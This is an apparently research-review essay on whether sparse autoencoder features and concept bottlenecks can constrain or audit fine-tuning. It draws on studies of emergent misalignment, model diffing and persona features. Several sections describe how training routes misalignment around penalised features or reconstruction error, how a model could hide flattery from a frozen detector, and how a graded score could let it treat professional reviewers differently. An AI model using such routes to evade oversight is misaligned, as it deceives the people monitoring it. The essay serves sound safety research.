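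The result with 100 features does not by itself show that the new features were the missing route, because longer lists generally reduced misalignment in the paper's other experiments too. Showing that would require comparing the combined list with 100 features found only in the original search.

It is also uncertain whether the activations of the original 20 features stayed low. The penalty covers only the replies in the training data, which are all about finance, but the misaligned answers were to questions on other topics. Training could have kept the features low in financial advice and let them rise elsewhere. Measuring the 20 features on the held-out questions would show whether this happened.

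### Other features or the reconstruction error

Even if incomplete coverage is the right explanation, it doesn't settle whether a reviewer could see the new route, which matters most for a readable record. The route could run through SAE features that weren't on the list, where a reviewer watching the whole dictionary might see it, or through the reconstruction error, where no feature would show it.

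The patching experiments can't separate these possibilities, because they replace the whole activation, including both the features and the error. A more precise experiment would replace only one of them. Write the misaligned model's activation as x̂ + e and the original model's as x̂₀ + e₀. The experimenter could then test two hybrids:

x̂₀ + e (original features, new error)

x̂ + e₀ (new features, original error)

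If the misalignment survived only with the new error, the error would be carrying it. If it survived only with the new features, holding down a longer list of features might stop it. The test could also be inconclusive, because the misalignment might need both parts, or combining mismatched halves might disrupt the model regardless of what they carried.

Steering with the newly found features is effective, which suggests that the dictionary captures at least part of the route. But the SAE's reconstruction error may well be part of the route too. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behavior suppressed by clamping features could be restored mainly through this error.

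### Keeping all features close to the original model

A less selective approach is to discourage changes in whichever features are most active. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this while training Gemma 2 2B and 9B on preference pairs. Their method, feature-level preference optimization, averages each feature's value over a reply, takes the largest features in the trained and original models, and computes

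D = (1/k) Σ (c_i − c⁰_i)²

where c_i and c⁰_i are the averages for feature i in the two models. The loss grows when D is large on the rejected reply. The main purpose was to find a cheap substitute for a KL penalty, which is costly because it has to cover every token in the vocabulary. It used about 17% less memory than a comparable method with a KL penalty. On the 2B model, a judge preferred its replies to those of four other preference-training methods in 50% to 55% of comparisons, and on the 9B model the results were closer to even.

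This constraint is loose because it averages over the reply. Training could raise "formal address" by 2 on half of the tokens and lower it by 2 on the other half without changing the average. Features outside the largest k are also not penalized.

Yin and colleagues got results more encouraging for labels when they held particular features in place. With the features for text formats left free, the trained model followed instructions to write JSON, a common data format, 46% of the time. When they held a single JSON feature near its original value, that rate dropped to 4%, but the model still wrote in capitals 73% of the time and highlighted text 55% of the time when instructed to. Holding features for French in place reduced French output from 80% to 3%, while German output was at 45% and Italian at 50%.

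The results of their safety test depended heavily on which features they held in place. Attempts to make the model misbehave succeeded 30% of the time without the constraint, 5% when they held harmful features in place, and 80% when they held safety-related features in place. In the last case, the constraint had apparently kept the model from learning to refuse. A company that held a "politeness" feature in place by mistake might likewise prevent the training it wanted.

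Yin and colleagues found these features by measuring which ones were active on matching text, so the results suggest that features that detect a topic can also be useful ones to hold down during training. However, JSON and French are easy to recognize and test. The models also trained for only one pass through the data, and BLOCK-EM worked well at that point too.

### Weight updates built from feature directions

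Another option is to build the weight update itself out of feature directions. LoRA writes the change to a weight matrix as

ΔW = B A

where B has only a few columns. Whatever the input, the update can add only combinations of those columns to the layer's output. If each column were the direction of a labelled feature, a reviewer could read off what the update was able to write.

In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) start training from columns built in roughly this way. They compare feature values on safe and harmful replies and keep the 30% of features that differ most. With a dictionary of 16,000 features, that is nearly 5,000 directions, more than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that best summarize a set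 of vectors, and use 16 of those directions as the columns of B.

This process loses the individual feature labels. Suppose a column is an equal mixture of 16 perpendicular features, one of them "ethics". Its cosine with "ethics" is 1/√16, or 0.25, so 94% of its squared length comes from the other 15 features. A real column can mix thousands of features. The analysis also favors directions that many features share, regardless of how strongly each feature separated safe replies from harmful ones.

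Even as a group, the 16 columns don't fit a label such as "safety" well. A language model that read the feature labels classified only about 35% of the selected features as concerning safety, compared with 5% or less of random features.

Training then moves the columns. Wang and colleagues found that the average angle between the starting and final subspaces was 41 degrees for Gemma 2 2B, 44 for Llama 3.1 8B and 54 for Gemma 2 9B. A direction turned 54 degrees out of a subspace keeps only about 35% of its squared length inside it, so a description of the starting columns is a poor description of the finished update.

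An extra term in the loss reduced the angles to between 10 and 13 degrees. On Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the share of safe replies from 96.8% to 95.2%, still well above the 87.6% for ordinary LoRA. The drop seems acceptable for an update that stays close to known directions, but the directions are still mixtures. The matrix A, which determines when the update acts, is learned from raw activations and has no labels either.

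This work is better evidence that SAE directions are a good starting point for training than that the result is readable. On Gemma 2 9B, the model whose subspace turned furthest, the method without the extra term produced safe replies 99.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA.

### The case against training on interpretability tools

All of these methods use an interpretability tool as part of the training objective, which some AI safety researchers think is dangerous. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two prominent warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, and called training on a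 tool that examines how the model works "The Most Forbidden Technique". These researchers worry that the tool would stop working just when developers needed it to detect a problem.

BLOCK-EM's longer runs look much like the predicted failure, although the damage was limited. The rest of the SAE could still help locate features that steered the misalignment, so training had got around the penalty on the chosen features without making the whole SAE useless. Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew to look again because they had tested the model's answers, which someone who trusted the penalty would have had no reason to do.

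Byrnes agrees with the warnings for straightforward training of language models, but he thinks the most obvious failure can be avoided if the interpretability tool influences the reward and the reward doesn't directly change the part of the system that the tool reads. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must respond to the belief. He argues that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the bad feeling can change what people want without directly changing what they believe about the friend.

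BLOCK-EM doesn't meet this condition. Its penalty sends gradients through the SAE's encoder into the weights that produce the SAE's input, so training can change that input. An adapter on a frozen model comes closer to meeting it, because the layers that supply the SAE's input can't change.

In a footnote, Byrnes concedes that the condition isn't enough. Suppose a system already knows two ways to deceive people, and only one sets off the detector. If it happens to use the other one and gets a reward, training will make it do so more often. The system then ends up evading the detector even though nothing has tampered with the detector itself.

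### Goodfire's claims

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, is more optimistic, though it has a commercial interest because it plans to sell the idea that these tools can guide training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire agrees with the critics that the simplest approach, removing a feature's direction from the gradient, fails. The essay's example is a model that trains on math solutions written in the style of a pirate. Developers might want it to learn the math without the style, but if they remove the pirate features' directions from the gradient, Goodfire says, the model learns another way to represent the style.

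Nadaf ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. The directions came from comparing the model's activations on identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, so they weren't SAE features. Removing them from the weight gradient made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the removal.

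The algebra shows why blocking a weight update along a direction doesn't keep activations from moving along it. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, and that u is the forbidden direction. If the update ΔW can't write along u, then uᵀΔW = 0. But when training elsewhere changes the input to a′, the output along u becomes

uᵀ(W + ΔW)a′ = uᵀWa′

which can differ from the original uᵀWa. The old weights can write along u in response to the new input. Another possibility is that ordinary training had hardly used those weight directions in the first place, so removing them made no difference. Nadaf offers this explanation for why similar edits to the finished weights failed.

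Removing the same directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning worked much better. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also learned none of the narrow bad behavior in its training data. Giving reckless advice in one domain may depend on the same directions as recklessness in general. BLOCK-EM's penalty preserved the narrow behavior much better, perhaps because it only limits changes from the original model instead of deleting part of the activation.

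Steering a model away from a direction during fine-tuning can leave it more misaligned than not steering at all. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a similar direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

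Goodfire says that other methods have held up so far. Its main example is training a model to hallucinate less. A probe estimates whether a statement is a hallucination, and the model receives a reward based on that estimate. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the same text, so training can change which statements the model makes but not how the copy represents them. Goodfire reports that this method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

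This arrangement meets Byrnes's condition, but the weakness in his footnote still applies. The trained model could learn to make false statements in a style that the frozen copy represents as true. In the politeness project, a frozen flattery detector would keep the assistant from hiding flattery in its activations, but the assistant might still learn subtler flattery that the detector misses.

Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving different ones for testing the finished model. In its essay, Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that tools that share an assumption may fail together. Two SAEs trained with different seeds would probably be a poor choice, because neither would detect a behavior that moved into structure too dense for any SAE to express.

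### The case for more research

Some safety researchers who do this work think the warnings treat an empirical question as settled. Every training objective optimizes an imperfect measure of good behavior, and developers already accept this when they reward a model's replies. Some things developers care about may also be easier to specify using the model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it recognized a test. Interpretability tools aren't yet reliable enough to serve as the final check on a model, so developers lose less by using them in training than they would if the tools were that reliable.

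They also argue that a constraint doesn't always need to withstand everything training could do to it, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. Suppose that flattery lowers the politeness loss by 0.05 more than plain courtesy does. A penalty that adds 0.1 to the loss for flattery would be enough to favor courtesy, as long as evading the penalty is difficult. But if the assistant could improve its score only by flattering people, training would keep pushing it toward flattery until it found a way around the penalty.

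BLOCK-EM's single-pass results fit this argument well, because a model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming misaligned in general. The argument's limits show in the longer runs, where misalignment came back even though the narrow behavior was still available, perhaps because a broader change helped the model fit the last details of the data. By the same reasoning, a frozen detector is safer than one that developers retrain every few hundred steps, since repeated retraining would reward the model for representations that no detector of that kind can read.

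## How well a fixed dictionary describes a model after fine-tuning

In model diffing, training isn't confined to features, so the results show how much of an ordinary update a fixed dictionary can express. In the simplest version, researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and encode both sets of activations with an SAE trained on the original model.

Let x₀ be the original model's activation on some token and x the fine-tuned model's. The change splits into two parts:

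x − x₀ = (x̂ − x̂₀) + (e − e₀)

A record of feature changes covers only x̂ − x̂₀. If politeness training added a flattery direction too weakly to activate any feature, the whole change would fall in e − e₀, and the record would show nothing. An engineer could measure the length of e − e₀ to find out how much the record leaves out, but the length wouldn't identify what is missing.

### Similar activations with different codes

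*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, each on a different task. Three copies were trained on 2,000 examples and the tool-calling copy on 50. Chopra compared each copy with the original on held-out text. The table gives the average cosine between the two models' activations and between their SAE codes, which come from a dictionary of about 262,000 features. Layer 7 is early in the model and layer 22 is late.

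| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School-level math | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning barely changes the activations but greatly changes the features underneath them. However, activations with a cosine of 0.96 before and after fine-tuning can still differ considerably. If they are equally long, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. Activations may also share a large component that carries little information about the text. If that component made up 90% of the squared length and didn't change, the cosine for everything else would be only 0.6.

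The SAE's thresholds can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions, and each is recorded only if its value exceeds 2:

| | Formal greetings | Thanks | Apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before training | 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Value after training | 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recorded before training | 3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Recorded after training | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |

The cosine between the two activations is 0.998, but the cosine between the two codes is 0.67. A reviewer would conclude that the assistant had stopped thanking people and started apologizing, even though each value had moved by only 0.2.

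Chopra argues that because the SAE's weights are frozen, any change in the codes reflects a change in the model. But a frozen encoder can still turn a small change in the activations into a large change in the codes. A better test would be to perturb the original activations with random vectors of the same length as the changes from fine-tuning, and measure how far the codes move. Chopra reports neither this control nor reconstruction errors for the fine-tuned models.

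The table gives some evidence that the direction of the change matters. At layer 22, training on harmful requests rotated the activations slightly less than training on tool calls did, but it changed the codes far more. If the encoder responded equally to changes in every direction, training on harmful requests would have changed the codes less. However, Chopra measured each model on text from its own task, so the difference may arise because one kind of text has more features near their thresholds.

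Other evidence suggests that thresholds cause a lot of disagreement between codes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) took graphs of how features influence a model and tried to translate them between SAEs trained with different seeds. A translation reproduced 85% of the target graph when it ignored which features were switched on, and 47% when it took that into account. That comparison used two SAEs on one model, so it doesn't show how much of Chopra's divergence has the same cause.

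Chopra also looked up the labels of the features that fine-tuning seemed most likely to switch on or off. At layer 22, programming features were the largest group for logical inference (40%) and math (25%), although neither task involves programming. These percentages come from only ten and 20 features, respectively. The paper's claim that safety training mostly affects early layers has even weaker support. It rests on 30 affected features at layer 7 and ten at layer 22, but the method selected ten features for every unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The codes themselves changed more at layer 22.

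### From base models to chat models

Companies make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to continue text. This is a much larger change than Chopra's, but Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* that the base model's SAE often remains useful, although researchers had expected otherwise. When they replaced the activations of a chat version of Mistral-7B with the base SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as with an SAE trained on the chat model.

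The base SAE failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount in fine-tuning. It also failed on extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed this second failure, compared with the 800 million tokens needed to train a new SAE. But Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether the adjusted features were still interpretable.

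*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six pairs of models. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 or 3. The paper proposes that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

To test this, they selected tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning reassigned the features, because the SAE still reconstructed the activations fairly well. That is plausible for changes this large, but they don't report the overlap for random changes of the same size, so activation thresholds could account for part of the low overlap.

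They also divided the squared length of the SAE's error on the chat model by the squared length of the change between models, and got ratios from 0.3 to 0.7. They read any ratio below 1 as a sign that the SAE captures what fine-tuning changed. But at a ratio of 0.5, the error's squared length is still half that of the entire change. Some of that error was there before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the ratio how much of the change the features missed.

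Galichin and colleagues' best evidence comes from refusals. Earlier work had found a single direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 base-SAE features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and fitted a combination of them to this direction. The combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Removing it from the activations still cut the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Features chosen by their activity in the base model worked much less well, and only five of the 64 were in both sets.

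An old dictionary can therefore contain enough of a new behavior to control it, even when the dictionary reconstructs the relevant direction badly. But the researchers already knew the refusal direction and used it to set the size of each feature. A reviewer looking for an unknown change would have no such direction to use.

### An outdated dictionary or a changed representation

When an SAE fits a fine-tuned model badly, the dictionary may be out of date, or the new activations may be harder for any dictionary to describe. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes by comparing the frozen SAE with a copy trained further on the new activations. The error that the extra training removes is the part due to the outdated dictionary.

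Training a model on its own output gradually makes it worse. In one study of this effect, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B trained for five generations, with each generation training on text written by the previous one. A control copy of each model trained on the same amount of real text. By the end, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times its control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's.

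The control matters because any further training makes a dictionary less accurate. Suppose the frozen SAE has an error of 35 on the self-trained model and 22 on the control, and that updating the SAE lowers these to 21 and 20. The gap between the models falls from 13 to 1, so 12 of the 13 points came from the outdated dictionary, and updating the SAE couldn't remove the other point.

The real results followed this pattern. The frozen SAEs got steadily worse compared with the control, and updating them removed most of the gap in reconstruction. In Gemma, the early layer hardly changed and the late layer changed a lot. Each model went through the five generations only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

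However, the updated features weren't always as useful. Gupte and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recognize properties such as a text's topic or language from the SAE's features. For Pythia, classifiers that used every feature did about as well as on the control. Classifiers limited to the single best feature did worse, and updating the SAE didn't fix this, because the information was spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after the update.

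A small example shows how a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly while its features lose their meanings. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length one for politeness and chess. A dictionary could contain p and c themselves, or the two mixtures

q₁ = (p + c)/√2

q₂ = (p − c)/√2

A polite message with the activation 2p has the code (2, 0) in the original dictionary and (1.41, 1.41) in the mixed one. Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly. But if an engineer kept the label "politeness" for q₁, half of that feature's squared length would come from the chess direction.

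This example can't show how often meanings change because it leaves out the sparsity penalty, which would favor the original dictionary on messages about only one of the two subjects. Freezing the SAE prevents this kind of mixing, but the fine-tuned model may still use an old direction for something new. In both cases, as with BLOCK-EM's longer runs, someone has to test the labels again on the fine-tuned model.

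### Crosscoders

Another approach is to train a new dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which gives the two models a single code f but separate decoder directions:

x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

x̂_chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

If feature j's direction is long in the chat model and has length zero in the base model, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature. If the two directions are about equally long, the models share the feature.

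Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that many of these apparently new features were already in the base model. The original crosscoder penalizes each feature by its value times the combined length of its two directions, which causes two kinds of mistake.

One is a form of feature shrinkage. Suppose a gratitude feature has a strength of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The penalty can reduce the 3 to 2.5 and the 0.4 to zero, as in the earlier shrinkage example. The crosscoder then lists gratitude as new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

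The other mistake is to split a shared feature in two. A single gratitude feature with directions of length one in both models has a penalty of 2 when its value is 1. Two separate gratitude features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2, so splitting the feature doesn't raise the loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

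Latent scaling tests whether a feature that seems new in the chat model is also present in the base model. It finds the multiple of the feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 suggests it is about equally present in both models. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently new features failed this test.

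Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features, largely solved both problems. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long directions, and splitting a shared feature now uses two of the allowed active features instead of one. The remaining chat-only features were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, another to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the replies.

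Minder and colleagues also ran the kind of swap suggested earlier for BLOCK-EM. They fed the chat model's later layers one model's reconstruction plus the other model's error.

Using the chat model's features closed 59% of the gap between the two models' output probabilities over full replies, and using only the dictionary's error closed slightly more. Over the first nine tokens, the features closed 78% and the error did much worse. The dictionary therefore captured most of what fine-tuning changed at the start of a reply, but over a full reply the error carried at least as much of the change. A politeness record could therefore account for the greeting but miss flattery later in the reply.

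Even with better training, crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active in different places. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to label.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs and crosscoders to compare six kinds of preference training on three model families. It found that the same method could change features differently in each family. Its SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, compared with 2 billion for the base SAEs in *Feature Drift*, so its results are weak evidence about particular features.

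### The persona features

The strongest evidence for a fixed dictionary comes from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, the work that inspired BLOCK-EM. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations from ordinary training text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car repair, and used the same SAE to find what had changed.

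They ranked the features by how much their activity rose on 44 test prompts, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original model answer like a cartoon villain, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in their main comparison.

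Here the feature's label, based on what activates it, did predict its effect. Several of the other nine features were less obvious. Four concerned sarcasm or satire, which makes sense for a model trained on bad advice, but others had labels like "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", and few reviewers would object to a rise in either.

The feature's activity also gave an early warning of misalignment. It rose substantially when just 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared in the tests only once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The researchers already knew which feature to watch, but that knowledge may not be essential. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, and a person could read that many labels.

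In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A record should therefore list decreases as well as increases.

But the features that change most aren't always the ones that cause the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, scored each feature direction d by

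−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a particular reply. The score is high when the direction is unusually strong and makes that reply more likely. They compared the scores for good and bad replies to the same prompt. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity. The score also uses the activation directly instead of the SAE's code, so small movements across a threshold don't affect it.

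They applied the method to a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, much like the flattery a politeness project might produce by accident. The top feature was the same one as for misalignment. It was most active on heated political argument, and turning it up made replies provocative and extreme. It was also the strongest feature they found for producing undesirable validation. A reviewer checking for flattery would probably look at a feature for "agreement with the user" and ignore one for political outrage.

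Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behavior was and had prompts that produced it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the old dictionary still fitted the model and the misalignment was probably among the largest changes. Months of varied training would change many more features, and the important ones could be far down the list. All of these comparisons, like tests of a model's replies, can miss a change if nobody runs the text that triggers it.

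## Models and prompts built from readable units

SAEs always leave out part of the activation, because researchers fit them to models that have already learned to use all of it. An engineer could instead train a model from the start with later layers that receive only readable units. This design, called a hard bottleneck, has no reconstruction error to keep or discard, because the later layers never learn to depend on anything else.

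### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

The best-studied example is the concept bottleneck model. One network scores the input on a list of concepts that people have named, such as "greets the reader" or "says thanks", and another predicts the answer from those scores alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy often suffers, because the bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the concepts don't cover.

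A score can also carry information beyond its label, a less obvious problem that researchers call concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every four and five from the data and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze that network and trained another to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The correct answer to both concept questions was always no, so the scores should have been useless and the accuracy 50%, but it was 69%.

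The extra accuracy came from the scores being graded. A digit that looks slightly like a four gets a slightly higher "is a 4" score, so the score also indicates where the digit lies among the others. Both scores correlated strongly with the direction in which the images vary most, and position along that direction predicts with 86% accuracy whether a digit is odd or even. The concept network had never been trained on the odd-or-even task, so this leakage needed no optimization pressure on the scores.

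Joint training made leakage much worse. In another experiment, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer, which was yes if at least two of them held. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model only two of the concepts and trained both networks together. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The true values of two concepts settle the answer when they agree and give no clue when they disagree. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are of the undecided kind, so a quarter of the comparisons are ties, and the best possible AUC is

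1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875

The model reached 0.999. Its two scores had picked up information about the missing concept, and each alone predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled score to hold the missing concept didn't reliably help, because training often made it encode something else. In a separate experiment, removing the correlations between concepts didn't prevent leakage either.

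Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit that predicts a concept may also encode other information. They propose penalizing that additional information.

### A score of 0.71 or 0.72

A small example shows how little room a leak needs. Suppose that a politeness model has one readable score s, for "formal greeting", and that people reading the record treat anything above 0.5 as a yes. Two users both write "Dear Sir or Madam". The score is 0.71 for an ordinary user and 0.72 for a professional reviewer. The later network gives a polite reply with probability

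p = σ(1000 (s − 0.715))

where σ is the logistic function. For the ordinary user, the value in the outer brackets is −5 and the probability is 0.7%. For the professional reviewer, it is +5 and the probability is 99.3%. The record lists a formal greeting in both cases.

Training the concept score to be accurate barely discourages this. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −log s, which is 0.342 at a score of 0.71 and 0.329 at 0.72, so the lower score adds about 0.014 to the penalty. If the training data reward treating the two users differently, the signal cuts the loss on the reply from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to 0.007, a reduction about 50 times as large as the added penalty.

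SAE feature values are also graded, so a trigger rule of the form v = g(f) can't use the reconstruction error but could still single out professional reviewers by differences in the second decimal place of the "formal greetings" feature.

Rounding the score to one decimal place before the later network receives it would close this channel, since both users would get 0.7. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding all the way to yes or no, on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, while yes-or-no scores reduced it to about 50%, as they should.

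Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no scores can leak, partly because they define leakage differently. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer that graded scores carry beyond what yes-or-no scores do. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) likewise holds that yes-or-no concepts can't leak if the model learns them separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Twenty yes-or-no concepts can distinguish about a million inputs. This broader kind of leakage also matters for a feature record, because the pattern of active features can identify a text even if every value is rounded.

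### Steerling-8B

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. An automatic annotator first tagged over a trillion tokens of training text with 33,732 concepts. Just before the output step, the model splits its activation into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and r is the remainder. The output step is linear, so each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and r.

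The term r bypasses the concepts, so the bottleneck isn't a hard one. Madsen and colleagues kept r because removing it reduced capability too much in a smaller trial. In their further-trained model, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the share a person could read is lower. The design also leaves unexplained the ordinary transformer layers that compute the concept scores.

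Madsen and colleagues recognize the risk of leakage, such as a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. To limit it, they often replaced the model's predicted scores with the annotations during training. Late in the main run, as the model relied more on its own predictions and saw more heavily masked text, the labelled and unlabelled parts began to carry overlapping information. Further training with a revised penalty reduced their measure of overlap by 19%. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics directly tests whether a labelled score carries information its label omits.

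Building concept directions into the model didn't guarantee that steering with them would work. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly the researchers added their directions. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept with text quality, steering scored 1.02 and prompting scored 1.16. After the researchers trained the model to respond to added concepts, steering scored 1.15. So steering with a feature can work poorly if the model wasn't trained on such edits, even when the feature is part of its computation.

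The loss in performance was moderate, with Steerling-8B's average benchmark score within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times as much compute. To test the labels, people saw the words most associated with a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. They gave the automatic labels an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. Like most evaluations of SAE labels, these ratings test what a concept detects rather than what it produces.

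### Parity bottleneck layers

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a stricter bottleneck inside the model. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In the paper's models, every MLP receives only what is decoded from a sparse code of 48 active features, out of about 33,000 in the main versions.

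Storing and searching a large learned dictionary at every layer would take a lot of memory and compute, so these dictionaries are fixed in advance. The first features are the individual entries of the activation. The model computes the direction of every other feature from the feature's number, written in binary. The coordinates of these directions all have the same size and differ only in sign. For each coordinate, a fixed mask selects some of the binary digits, and the coordinate is negative if they contain an odd number of 1s and positive otherwise. For feature 5, which is 101 in binary, a mask that selects the first two digits gives a negative coordinate because they contain one 1, while a mask that selects the first and last digits gives a positive coordinate because they contain two.

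To find the active features, the encoder first picks the largest entries of the activation. It then scores only the features linked to those entries, which avoids comparing the activation with the whole dictionary.

The masks come from the theory of error-correcting codes and guarantee that no two directions are close to parallel. In the larger model, whose activations have 2,048 entries, the absolute cosine between any two directions is at most about 0.045. By the spark bound, if an edit can be written with 11 or fewer of these features, every other way of writing it uses more. The layers use 48 features at a time, so the guarantee does not cover the full code.

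Training determines what the model uses each fixed direction for, and people still have to label the features afterwards. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues treat them as two features.

The larger model has 1.3 billion parameters and needed 6.7 times as much text as an ordinary transformer to reach about the same loss. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to process, so training took about eight times as long overall. By the same calculation, training took about 14 times as long for a model with about 200 million parameters.

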